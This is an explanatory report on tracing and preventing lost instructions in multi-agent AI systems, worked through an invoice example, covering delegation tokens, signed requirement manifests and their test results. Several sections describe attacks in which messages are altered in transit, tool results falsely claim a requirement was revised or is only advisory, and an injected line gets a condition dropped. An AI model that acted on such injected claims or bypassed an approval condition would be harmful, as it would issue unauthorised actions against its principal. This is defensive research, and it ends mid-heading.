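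The Who&When benchmark established the task in 2025. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its dataset has 184 failed runs by two agent systems using GPT-4o, with the decisive step marked in each run. Newer tests are larger. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used 1,228 failed runs, some with errors that researchers had planted. Its method matched or beat seven alternatives at finding the right step on every part of the test, and it outperformed simply giving the model the whole log by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points.

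Methods usually score higher at naming the responsible agent than at finding the responsible step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a marked gap between the two scores for every method it compared. In the invoice example, the orchestrator would be the right agent, but a developer would still need to know whether to fix its briefs or its summaries.

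The original mistake is also hard to spot because later steps tend to look worse. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination". Subagent B's decision to send 11 invoices looks more alarming than a harmless-sounding summary written 40 minutes earlier.

Guo and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know where information came from. Their method first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. For the most likely links, it then compares the two steps and judges whether the later one introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In one run, a program correctly output Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the answer.

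Links alone helped inconsistently, but adding the comparison raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four parts of the test where the researchers measured this. On three parts of the test, checking 13% to 23% of the links worked at least as well as checking them all. In the invoice log, an investigator can follow the links from entry 8 to entry 6, but also has to compare entry 6 with entries 1 and 3 to find the missing condition. Recorded links would at least spare a model from guessing which brief came from which message.

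These scores may not apply to tracing lost instructions. The benchmarks measure how well the cause of a failed task can be identified, and a run that sent 11 correct invoices too early might count as a success. Comparable measurements of human investigators are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether a person with the same log would do better.

### Storage, privacy and timing

To show exactly what a subagent had in its context, a log needs the input to every model call. Since the harness sends the whole context again at each step, saving every input in full quickly becomes expensive. If each of n steps adds s tokens, the total is

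s · n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 500 tokens, logging the full input at every step of a 200-step run stores about 10 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A log can instead store each piece of text once, under its hash, and record each input as the previous one plus whatever was added. A compaction starts a new chain of inputs. In this example, the method cuts the stored text about a hundredfold without losing anything.

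Privacy is harder to deal with. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and the invoice log would hold vendors' names, amounts and perhaps bank details. Replacing the text with hashes offers limited protection, because anyone who knows all of an invoice's text except the amount can hash every plausible amount until one matches. Mixing in a secret random value prevents this, but the investigator still can't read the brief from its hash.

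Mishra and Sharad's log records the kind of action, the kind of resource, its sensitivity and whether the action reached outside the company, but none of the content. This is enough to raise an alarm when a delegation's activity widens without a new approval. For the invoices, the first message to an outside address would stand out because no approval came before it. But the log couldn't show whether the orchestrator had left the condition out or the subagent had ignored it. A company could reasonably keep this kind of record for everything and store the full text of instructions, briefs and summaries separately, with tighter access and a deletion date.

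Investigators read these logs after the event, so even a perfect log would not have stopped any of the 11 invoices. But some of the same queries could run before an invoice is sent. Besides checking the revision number, the accounting tool could search the log for the manager's approval. It would have found none and refused to send the invoices. For this to work, the log has to be complete and available at the moment of sending, whereas an investigator can wait a day for a missing entry to arrive.

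## Signed records of who delegated what

A system can give each subagent a delegation token, which is a signed record of who authorised whom to do what, and until when. The subagent presents this token with every request, so the tool doesn't have to search a log for the manager's approval.

The signer computes a digital signature from a text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to the text. Changing one character of the text makes the check fail. Each new token can also include the hash of the previous one, as in Liu and Yu's signed linked list. Some systems use an HMAC instead, a code that software computes from the text and a shared secret. Checking an HMAC requires that same secret, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

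### One token, from issue to check

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a token gains a signed block at each handoff. For the invoices, the token might look like this:

| Time | Signer | What the block grants |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Manager's system | The orchestrator may read vendor records and draft the 12 listed invoices, with at most three delegations, until 10:25 |
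| 9:31 | Orchestrator | Subagent A may draft the 12 listed invoices until 10:25. Purpose: "process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" |

Neither block grants permission to send, because the manager hasn't approved anything yet.

When subagent A wants to save a draft, it attaches the token to its request. The accounting tool then makes these checks:

1. Both signatures match the public keys of the manager's system and the orchestrator.
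2. The second block grants nothing that the first did not.
3. The token covers drafting this particular invoice.
4. The token has not expired, the chain is within its limit, and the delegation has a stated purpose.

If subagent A takes "process" to include sending and tries to send an invoice, the tool rejects the attempt at step 3. The brief no longer contains the approval condition, but the tool still enforces it because the manager's system withheld permission to send. After the manager approves, the system can issue a new token that includes that permission.

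This works only for conditions that match a permission. Withholding a tool can't express "check whether the third total looks right". It also requires a tool with separate actions for drafting and sending.

The token does not stop subagent A from acting on the disputed invoice, which the manager withdrew at 10:00. When subagent A reaches that invoice at 10:20, the token still lists it and has five minutes left, so every check passes and the tool saves the draft.

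### Authority that can only shrink

Step 2 enforces attenuation, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but may not widen it. If σ_i is the set of permitted actions after i delegations, then

σ_{i+1} ⊆ σ_i

Prakash traces the idea of letting the holder of a token narrow it to macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon starts with an identifier and an HMAC made with the issuer's secret key k. The holder can add a condition c, such as "drafting only", and compute a new code from the old one:

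s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s_i = HMAC(s_{i−1}, c_i)

The holder then passes on the list of conditions and only the latest code. A subagent can add another condition in the same way, without contacting the issuer. But to remove the last condition, it would need the previous code, which it can't work out from the one it has.

The service at the end needs the secret key k to recompute the chain, so any service that can check a macaroon could also forge one. This is tolerable inside one company but awkward between companies. Tomašev and colleagues proposed macaroon-based tokens for AI agents but, as Prakash points out, did not release a protocol or any code.

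AIP instead uses public-key signatures, through an existing token format called Biscuit, so a receiver can check every block without being able to create one. The ban on widening a token's permissions also depends on the receiver's software, though Prakash describes it as a cryptographic guarantee. An orchestrator could add a validly signed block that grants permission to send, and the receiver would reject the token only because it compares that block with the earlier one. In 100 attempts to widen a token's tools, budget or expiry, both versions of Prakash's software made this comparison correctly.

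Attenuation can also stop legitimate work, as the narrowing policy in *MasDrift* did.

### Four designs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people already use to give one app access to data in another and to log in through an outside account. The user logs in to an OpenID Provider, a service that confirms identities, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. Any service that trusts the provider can verify all three.

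They also consider letting people state permissions in ordinary language, but conclude that this isn't reliable enough on its own, since a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts. They suggest that a model translate the user's words into structured rules, which the user reviews before the rules take effect. The manager would then see whether "issue nothing before I approve" had become a block on sending. They leave testing the translation to future work.

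Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. The first signature covers the person's identity, the session, any listed tools and a free-text statement of intent. The manager's exact words could go in that last field and reach every subagent, which would let a subagent see the approval condition even if its brief had lost it. Each agent then adds a hop with a summary of what it is doing. The signature on hop n covers the list

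[first signature, hop 1, …, hop n−1, hop n]

so a change to any hop breaks that hop and all later ones.

In version 0.1 of HDP, every hop is signed with the issuer's key, so a signature doesn't show which agent produced the hop. If every agent holds that key, a compromised agent could forge the manager's authorisation. If agents have to ask the issuer to sign, they need a connection to it at each handoff. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. HDP also records what the person authorised without enforcing it, and its hops don't narrow that authorisation.

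AIP has two formats. The compact format is an ordinary signed web token for a single handoff, and nobody can narrow it after signing. In the chained format, used in the invoice example, each delegating agent signs with its own key. A short-lived subagent can use its public key as its name, so a receiver needs no directory to look it up. For longer-lived agents, the receiver fetches the key from a web address.

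Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, puts a central service in charge of every handoff. An agent asks this service for permission to delegate, and the service checks the request and issues a token:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h_p, t_exp, sig)

Here src is the agent handing over the task, dst is the agent receiving it, σ is the set of permitted actions, and ι is the intent, stored as text and as a list of numbers representing its meaning. π is the set of policies that apply, h_p is the hash of the parent token, t_exp is the expiry time, and sig is the service's signature. The prototype signs tokens with HMAC, so a tool must either ask the central service to check a token or hold a secret that would also let it forge one.

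| Design | Who signs each handoff | Can a receiver check it offline? | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The user signs one grant to an agent | Partly, since it relies on the OpenID Provider | Set in the token | Optional address where services can check |
| HDP 0.1 | The issuer's key, for every hop | Yes, with the issuer's public key and the session identifier | 24 hours by default | None |
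| AIP, chained | Each delegating agent | Yes, once it has the public keys | Under an hour advised | Optional list, which the software doesn't check |
| SentinelAgent | The central service | No | Set in the token | The service cancels a token and all its descendants |

Speed is unlikely to decide between them. In ten runs of a real delegation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2,749. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. Dalugoda puts a ten-hop HDP token at 4 to 8 kilobytes and its verification at under 2 milliseconds. SentinelAgent takes about 20 milliseconds per step, of which about 15 go on comparing intent. (Patil estimates that 10,000 steps an hour would need 56 hours of processor time a day, but at 20 milliseconds each it comes to about 1.3.)

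All of this is early work. AIP has open-source versions in Python and Rust, but Prakash hasn't deployed it in production. HDP has a public TypeScript kit and an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. SentinelAgent is a prototype of about 350 lines.

The security tests are also narrow. Prakash made 600 attempts to misuse AIP tokens, 100 of each of six kinds, and the software rejected them all. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. It did not stop delegations that went beyond the permitted depth or left the purpose field empty, both of which break rules that AIP introduces. The purpose rule helps auditors, but "process the 12 vendor invoices by Friday" satisfies it without identifying which version of the instruction the subagent has.

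### Can software compare the wording?

SentinelAgent is the only one of these designs that tries to check whether a brief still serves the original request. It compares each new task description with the first one in the chain, so small changes at successive handoffs can't slip through just because each is close to the last. The check has three layers:

1. A filter rejects descriptions that contain suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
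2. A natural-language inference model judges whether the new task contradicts the original goal. This kind of model takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first text includes the goal and the sentence "The agent performs only tasks that support this goal." The second describes the new task.
3. If the model finds a contradiction but the task includes an ordinary work word, such as "verify" or "generate", and no suspicious ones, the service ignores the contradiction.

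The third layer exists because these models tend to treat a change of topic as a contradiction, and a legitimate subtask often looks like a change of topic.

The off-the-shelf model caught only 1.7% of malicious task descriptions. After Patil trained it on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3% but wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless ones. With the third layer, the full system raised no false alarms. The intent check caught only 3 of 23 careful paraphrases of malicious tasks.

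Patil also built a benchmark of 150 attacks and 366 harmless scenarios. The paper again reports 88.3% detection for the trained model on this benchmark, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that rate, so this seems to be the earlier figure carried over. With the untrained model, the intent check caught 20 of the 150 attacks.

The complete system caught all 150, but so did two simpler checks that don't compare wording. One allows only listed operations, and the other allows only listed types of output. Patil acknowledges designing both the defence and the attacks, and choosing each category of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The intent check can still be useful for stopping a bad delegation before any work starts.

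The benchmark has no category for briefs that lost a condition by accident, so it doesn't test whether this method would notice a dropped "not". The answer probably depends on how the word disappears.

Suppose the manager's instruction is "do not issue invoices before I approve", and the brief becomes "issue invoices before the manager approves". A simple similarity score could easily miss the change, because the two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words. An inference model is more likely to catch it, because it is designed to detect contradictions. But if the brief were "generate the invoices and issue them before the manager approves", the third layer would discard the warning because the brief includes "generate".

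Omission is harder to catch, and a better model wouldn't help. Let A be "prepare the 11 invoices" and B be "issue none before the manager approves". The manager's instruction is A and B together, and

A ∧ B ⊨ A

The full instruction implies the shortened brief, so a perfect inference model would correctly classify the brief as following from the instruction. The brief is still dangerous, because the subagent will treat anything the brief doesn't forbid as allowed.

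Running the comparison the other way would expose the gap, because A doesn't imply B. But it would also flag nearly every sensible division of labour, since a brief for collecting vendor records shouldn't imply the whole request. The reversed test would be useful only if it were given the conditions that apply to each subagent, and an orchestrator that loses the approval condition has already got those wrong.

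Some descriptions are also ambiguous. Patil wrote eight that fit both a proper and an improper purpose, such as "Archive processed applications with full documentation", which could mean keeping good records or keeping data without authority. The untrained model detected no contradiction in any of the eight, and the trained model detected none in six. "Process the 12 vendor invoices" is ambiguous in the same way.

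### What A2A and AP2 sign

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for agents that send each other tasks, often between companies. Each agent publishes a card with its address, skills and login requirements. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide, explains how to sign a card by putting its fields into a standard order and format and then signing the result. A client can then detect whether someone has altered the card, for example to redirect tasks to a different address. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Signing is optional, and according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a client needs a policy on which signers to accept and what to do when a card is revoked.

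The card's signature doesn't cover the tasks sent to the agent. In the A2A specification's example messages, the web request's header contains a bearer token, which lets whoever holds it call the agent, but the text isn't signed. A guide on DEV Community explains that the protocol deliberately leaves identity out of the message and relies on the web connection to establish it. An encrypted connection stops outsiders from changing a brief in transit, but neither company could later use it to prove to a third party what the brief said.

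Developers can add that proof themselves. A2A messages can carry extra data, and AIP defines a field there for its tokens. Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes a project that already signed its cards but found that a reviewer still couldn't prove what one agent had asked another to do. For every message, the project now signs a receipt containing a hash of the text.

In A2A, a subagent that needs approval can put its task into a state called AUTH_REQUIRED, and an agent above it can pass the request further up. Ghumare stresses that entering this state authorises nothing, and that a credential obtained for one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. In the invoice case, subagent B could pause before sending, and the request could reach the manager.

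The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) includes more of what the user wants in its signed records. Google announced AP2 in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards. AP2 calls its signed authorisations mandates, which is a narrower meaning than the word has in "a subagent's mandate". According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay.

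If the user is present, they see the final purchase details on a screen that no language model controls, and approve the purchase there. If they will be away, they approve a set of limits, such as a maximum price, and the signed mandate names the agent's public key. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant checks that the purchase falls within the limits.

The shopping agent writes the contents of the mandate, restating what the user asked for, and the user reads them before signing. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also requires an agent that will buy in the user's absence to repeat back its interpretation of what they want. This read-back goes to the user rather than to an orchestrator.

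The protection doesn't yet extend to subagents, because AP2's current specification doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating a mandate to another. AP2 mandates do have version numbers, as in "mandate.payment.1", but these identify the mandate's format, not the revision of the user's instruction.

### What a valid token leaves open

Suppose subagent A presents its AIP token at 10:20, and every signature and limit is in order. The accounting tool can then answer the four questions about the brief only in part:

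| Question | What the valid token shows |
|---|---|
| Which revision did the brief come from? | Only what the issuer recorded, and not whether a newer revision exists |
| Did the restatement keep the meaning? | Nothing |
| Is anything missing? | Nothing about missing words, though a missing permission still blocks the action |
| Who wrote it? | Which key signed each block |

Even the last answer has limits. The signature covers the purpose in the token, but the orchestrator may send the full brief separately. Unless the token includes a hash of that brief, someone could pair a genuine token with different instructions. And if an attacker controls the orchestrator's key, a false block will look real. (Co-signing between companies, as Liu and Yu propose for delegation records, helps with some thefts of this kind.)

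Dalugoda notes that the protocol alone can't detect when an attacker tricks a legitimate agent into recording a misleading summary of its own action. For the same reason, it wouldn't detect an honest misreading.

HDP comes closest to recording revisions. When a person changes what they have authorised, the issuer can create a new token that names the old one as its parent. Anyone holding the token for revision 2 could see which token it replaced, but a subagent holding only the old token would see no sign of the new one. None of HDP's seven checks tests for a successor, so within the same session the old token stays valid until it expires. With the default setting, a token issued at 9:30 would keep authorising work on the disputed invoice until 9:30 the next morning.

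A signature is evidence of what someone signed in the past, so an offline check can't show whether the manager has since changed the instruction. The tool has to consult a current source to find out. Shorter expiry times reduce the problem without removing it.

SentinelAgent requires the tool to get approval from the central service for each high-risk action, including sending data outside and financial transactions. For medium-risk actions, agents check for cancellations at fixed intervals, and low-risk actions are audited afterwards. If the manager's system cancelled the old token at 10:00, the next attempt to send an invoice would fail. But the manager's system would have to recognise that revision 2 calls for a cancellation, because the central service doesn't read the manager's messages. Cancelling the orchestrator's token would also cancel every token below it, so work on the other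 11 invoices would stop until the service issued new ones.

If the central service goes offline, agents can't get approval for high-risk actions, and an attacker who takes it over can authorise anything. Patil simulated three copies of the service, with any two able to approve a token, and the system kept working correctly when one copy crashed or produced false signatures. For the invoices, it would probably be enough for the accounting tool to accept an offline token for drafting, where a stale mandate wastes only a few minutes of work, and require a live check before it sends anything.

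## Signing the requirements and checking the result against them

A delegation token can allow work on 11 invoices, but it can't require all 11 to be ready by Friday. A requirement manifest can. It is an itemised list of what the principal asked for, and each item has a quotation from the request and a test that code can run on the result. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues sign such a list, send it with the handoff and check the final decision against it. (They are a different group from the Chen behind *Governance Decay*.)

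### From a request to a checked decision

The pipeline has six steps:

1. The orchestrator, the only agent that reads the request, lists each mandatory requirement as a word-for-word quotation and a predicate, which is a statement about the result that is either true or false.
2. Code drops any item whose quotation doesn't occur in the request, and any item whose predicate it can't parse.
3. Code numbers the remaining items, adds an identifier for the task, puts everything into a standard format and signs it. No model ever sees the key.
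4. On receipt, code checks the signature and the format. If either is wrong, the system refuses to continue, and no subagent starts work.
5. Two subagents each propose values for their part of the task, and another model, the merger, combines them into a final decision. Code tests this decision against every predicate.
6. If a test fails, the merger gets one chance to repair its decision, with the violated quotations in front of it. If the new decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

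Predicates combine named settings and whole numbers using equals, at most, not, and, or, and if-then. For the invoices, after the manager's ten o'clock message, the manifest could look like this:

| Item | Quotation | Revision | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | "prepare the 12 approved vendor invoices by Friday" | 1 | undisputed_drafts = 11 and finish_day ≤ 5 |
| M2 | "leave out the disputed invoice" | 2 | disputed_drafts = 0 |
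| M3 | "issue nothing before I approve" | 1 | if issued = 1, then approved = 1 |

Monday is day 1, and "issued" is 1 if any invoice goes out. The revision column is an addition, because the manifests in the study don't record revisions. It helps with M1, for example, where the quotation has 12 and the predicate has 11, which looks like a mistake to anyone who hasn't seen revision 2.

Suppose the merger decides to finish all 11 drafts on Thursday and send them without approval. M1 and M2 pass, but M3 fails because "issued" is 1 and "approved" is 0. The merger gets back the quotation "issue nothing before I approve" and can change "issued" to 0. If it doesn't, the system rejects the whole decision, including the 11 good drafts.

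M3 works only if the value of "approved" comes from a reliable source. In the study, the agents choose the value of every setting, so a merger could pass this test by setting "approved" to 1. The value should come from the accounting system's record of what the manager approved. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that follows this principle. It turns a company's written policy into code that allows or blocks each tool call. The code takes its facts from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

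### The handoffs and attacks compared

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 artificial tasks about IT access, finance approvals and vendor onboarding. Each task has three settings to decide, two mandatory requirements, some preferences, six irrelevant sentences and a draft rule that the requester has withdrawn. One requirement, for example, is that the vendor's remote access must be off if a security review takes place. The preferences conflict with the key requirement, so a system that loses that requirement and follows the preferences will break it.

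They compared six forms of handoff:

- free text, with no check
- JSON with a field for requirements, with no check
- the same JSON, with a model checking the decision
- an unsigned manifest, with code checking the decision
- a signed manifest, with code checking the decision
- a signed manifest built from the correct requirements, to show what would happen if the orchestrator made no mistakes

Each form went through five conditions. One had no attacker, and in another a model shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. The other three were attacks. In one, an intermediary altered the key requirement in transit. In another, a subagent received a tool result with the false claim that the requester had revised the requirement. In the third, the merger received a tool result with the false claim that the requirement was only advisory.

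### Fewer unsafe decisions, mostly through refusals

The main model was Qwen3-8B, with 1,440 runs. Each cell below gives the percentages of runs that ended in an unsafe decision, a refusal, and a decision that met every requirement. In about 2% of runs with a model-written manifest, the orchestrator produced no usable list.

| Handoff | No attack | Altered in transit | False revision | Called advisory |
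|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 / 0 / 37.5 | 91.7 / 0 / 8.3 | 75.0 / 0 / 25.0 | 60.4 / 0 / 39.6 |
| JSON | 56.2 / 0 / 43.8 | 91.7 / 0 / 8.3 | 64.6 / 0 / 35.4 | 52.1 / 0 / 47.9 |
| JSON, model checker | 18.8 / 45.8 / 35.4 | 52.1 / 29.2 / 18.8 | 16.7 / 47.9 / 35.4 | 18.8 / 47.9 / 33.3 |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6 / 35.4 / 47.9 | 79.2 / 14.6 / 4.2 | 14.6 / 35.4 / 47.9 | 12.5 / 39.6 / 45.8 |
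| Signed manifest | 14.6 / 39.6 / 43.8 | 0 / 97.9 / 0 | 14.6 / 37.5 / 45.8 | 12.5 / 41.7 / 43.8 |
| Signed, correct list | 0 / 39.6 / 60.4 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 31.2 / 68.8 | 0 / 54.2 / 45.8 |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with signed manifests, but the share of correct results hardly changed (30.6% with JSON and 29.9% with signed manifests). The system with signed manifests instead refused in 59.0% of runs, while the system with JSON never refused.

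Under the same attacks, 35.4% of runs with an unsigned manifest ended in an unsafe decision, 29.9% in a refusal and 32.6% in a correct result. So testing decisions in code accounts for about 34 points of the fall in unsafe decisions, and signing for another 26. All 26 points come from the attack in transit. If an attacker rewrites a requirement in an unsigned manifest, the code tests the decision against the attacker's version, and 79.2% of these runs ended in an unsafe decision. With a signature, none did, because the system detected the change and refused every task. An attacker who can alter messages can therefore still stop the work.

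The manifests also reduced unsafe decisions when there was no attacker, but they didn't make Qwen3-8B much better at the task. With an unsigned manifest and no attack, 64.6% of the merger's first decisions broke a requirement, and the code caught most of them.

Signed manifests can also fail when nobody is attacking, because a relay that rewords or reformats the list breaks the signature. In the shortening condition, this happened in only 2.1% of runs, and the shares of unsafe decisions, refusals and correct results were the same as with no attack. But the relay had instructions to keep the format, and a less careful relay would presumably cause more refusals.

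### Recovering an altered message

A signature can show that a message has changed, but it can't restore the original. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) restores it by sending each message over several routes, such as different message brokers. With k = 2t + 1 routes, t + 1 carry the message and its hash, and the other t carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if the same hash arrives on more than half of the k routes.

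This needs no keys. An attacker who controls one route can alter the message and compute a matching hash, but the other routes will outvote it. The method fails if the attacker controls half of the routes or more. Routes that share a provider can fall to an attacker together, so the condition for withstanding the loss of any one provider is

max |G_j| < k/2

where G_j is the set of routes that depend on provider j. Five routes split two, two and one among three providers meet this condition, and five routes through one provider don't.

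In tests with five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design. All five routes ran through the same underlying service, so the tests don't show whether separate providers would fail independently.

Below the threshold, the receiver gets the original message and the work continues, whereas the signed manifests led to refusals. A system with signed manifests could get a similar benefit by having the orchestrator resend a rejected manifest by another route, though Chen and colleagues didn't try this. MIRROR assumes that the sender is honest and never interprets a message, so it can't catch a bad brief.

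### Code against a model as the checker

In the signed-manifest runs, Chen and colleagues also had a model check each first decision, but did not act on its verdict. They gave the model and the code the same manifest and decision. Under the two attacks that used false tool results, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code flagged 78.7% of them and the model flagged 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the code's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's.

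In the JSON runs, where the model's verdict decided the outcome, the three attacks led to 29.2% unsafe decisions, 41.7% refusals and 29.2% correct results. Most of the difference from signed manifests comes from the attack in transit, because a checker that receives only the altered text has nothing to compare it with. Token use was 1.51 times that of plain JSON with the model checker and 1.25 times with signed manifests, even including the extra model that checked decisions for the comparison.

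Chen and colleagues used one checker prompt and didn't try a stronger model, so the gap might be smaller with a better checker. But other studies also found weaknesses in model checkers. *OpenComputer* (2026), which presents test environments for agents that operate software, compared code and model checkers with human verdicts on 120 tasks. The code agreed with the humans on 113 tasks and the model agreed on 95, partly because the code could read the exact state of the application. In *MIRROR*'s tests, a model judge stopped nearly all attacks in one set of experiments but blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. In another set, it used 35 times as many tokens as the system without a judge.

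A model that checks results may also become less reliable when another model learns to influence it. *PROBE* (2026) trains an auditor to provoke agents into breaking their policies. During one training run, the number of actions that a model judge flagged as unconfirmed changes rose from 133 to 302, but a code predicate confirmed none of them. *PROBE* also notes that code predicates can miss real violations.

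### More capable models gain less

The benefit seen without an attacker mostly disappeared with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, each tested on 36 of the tasks. Each cell again lists unsafe decisions, refusals and correct results.

| Model and handoff | No attack | Altered in transit |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, JSON | 2.8 / 0 / 97.2 | 83.3 / 0 / 16.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed manifest | 11.1 / 2.8 / 63.9 | 0 / 77.8 / 0 |
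| gemma-4-12b, JSON | 8.3 / 0 / 91.7 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| gemma-4-12b, signed manifest | 16.7 / 5.6 / 77.8 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

With no attacker, both models did well with JSON and somewhat worse with signed manifests, because the code enforced requirements that the orchestrator had written down wrongly. With gpt-oss-20b, another 22.2% of runs failed because the orchestrator produced no usable manifest. An exploratory test of GPT-5.6 Luna on 12 tasks showed a similar pattern. It completed every task correctly with JSON and all but one with signed manifests, where it made one unsafe decision.

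If a company's models already follow structured handoffs, the case for a signed manifest depends mainly on whether anyone could alter messages between its agents. Chen and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, which may make fewer mistakes when writing the list.

### Mistakes made before signing

A signature protects whatever the orchestrator wrote, including any errors. Without an attacker, Qwen3-8B's manifests correctly captured 85.1% of the mandatory requirements. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct list, unsafe decisions fell to zero in every condition, so all of the unsafe decisions that had remained came from errors in the model's list. Without an attacker, correct results also rose from 43.8% to 60.4%, while refusals stayed at 39.6%.

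Checking the quotations caught few of these errors. The quotation and predicate checks together removed 10 of 149 items, only three of them for inaccurate quotations. Of the 139 that remained, 54 accurately quoted preferences that the orchestrator had marked as mandatory. Treating a preference as mandatory usually causes a needless refusal, while omitting a requirement can allow an unsafe decision.

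The withdrawn drafts are the closest thing in this study to a stale instruction. Chen and colleagues don't count how often the orchestrator treated one as a live requirement, but their figures limit how often it could have happened. Of the 139 items in Qwen3-8B's 47 manifests, 54 were preferences and about 80 matched a real requirement exactly. That leaves about five items, some of which may be real requirements with a wrong predicate, so at most about five manifests could have included a withdrawn draft. For gpt-oss-20b, the error scores imply that 28 manifests contained about five surplus items that weren't preferences, and some of these could be withdrawn drafts.

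Low numbers here would be weak evidence that orchestrators handle revisions well. Each task included the statement that the draft "was withdrawn and is not a requirement", and the prompt included an instruction to ignore withdrawn drafts. But to follow the manager's message, "leave out the disputed invoice; the rest stands", the orchestrator has to work out which part of an earlier message no longer applies.

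Studies differ widely in how much a model misses when it turns text into testable rules. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that its system found 60.6% of the requirements in a set of informal specifications. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) got output faithful to the source for 95.7% of 714 sentences. Their task was narrower, because the model read one sentence at a time and filled in a fixed template.

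A rule can accurately reflect the sentence it came from and still fail in use. Yu and colleagues found that code had to repair or reject 37% of the rules that a model extracted from an airline's policy, and 13% of those from a shop's, because they couldn't work as written. One rule required agents to authenticate the user before any action, which blocked the tools used to authenticate the user. A carelessly written version of M3 could likewise block the message that asks the manager for approval.

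Habib and colleagues check the meaning of each rule by translating it back into an English sentence and asking a model whether the source states it. This check found 26 of their 31 errors and sent about 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person for review, roughly two in three of them unnecessarily. For a short request like the manager's, it would be simpler to show the manager every predicate in plain English next to the quotation. The manager could check "If any invoice goes out, you have already approved it" in a few seconds.

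### Changing the request before it is signed

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that add one line to the text the orchestrator reads. The line was meant to get the key requirement cancelled, rewritten or left out. A quotation from this line passes the quotation check because the line is now part of the request. They then used the recorded runs to test extra checks applied just before signing.

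| Signed manifests | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, ordinary requests | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe, with the added line | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| Unsafe, with the added line and extra checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refused by the extra checks, with the added line | 77.1% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Refused by the extra checks, ordinary requests | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
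| Correct results, ordinary requests, before and after extra checks | 43.8% → 35.4% | 63.9% → 61.1% | 77.8% → 77.8% |

Before the extra checks, the added line cut Qwen3-8B's correct results to 20.8%, with 41.7% refusals. With gemma-4-12b, the system completed 2.8% of the tasks correctly and refused none. Every unsafe decision came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it.

The extra checks look for words such as "must", "never" and "only". Each item in the manifest has to quote a sentence containing such a word, and every such sentence in the request needs an item. If anything is missing, the code will not sign. The manifest failed the check for missing items in all 76 cases where the gate prevented an unsafe decision.

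With Qwen3-8B, the checks refused 22 ordinary requests (45.8%), but only four of those would have ended correctly without the checks. Seven would have ended in an unsafe decision, and 11 would have failed or led to a refusal later.

The results for the added line are a best case, because Chen and colleagues designed the checks after seeing the attack succeed and took some of the word lists from the attack's phrasing. They didn't test attacks with other wording. The checks can also pass an item that quotes the right sentence but has a wrong number in its predicate.

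The checks can also fail on instructions written in ordinary language. "Issue nothing before I approve" contains none of the words on the list, and neither do the manager's other instructions. The checks would therefore block the signing of the invoice manifest, and wouldn't detect whether the orchestrator had left out the approval condition. The draft specification lets a user confirm an item that lacks such a word, but the tested version did not include this option.

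### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

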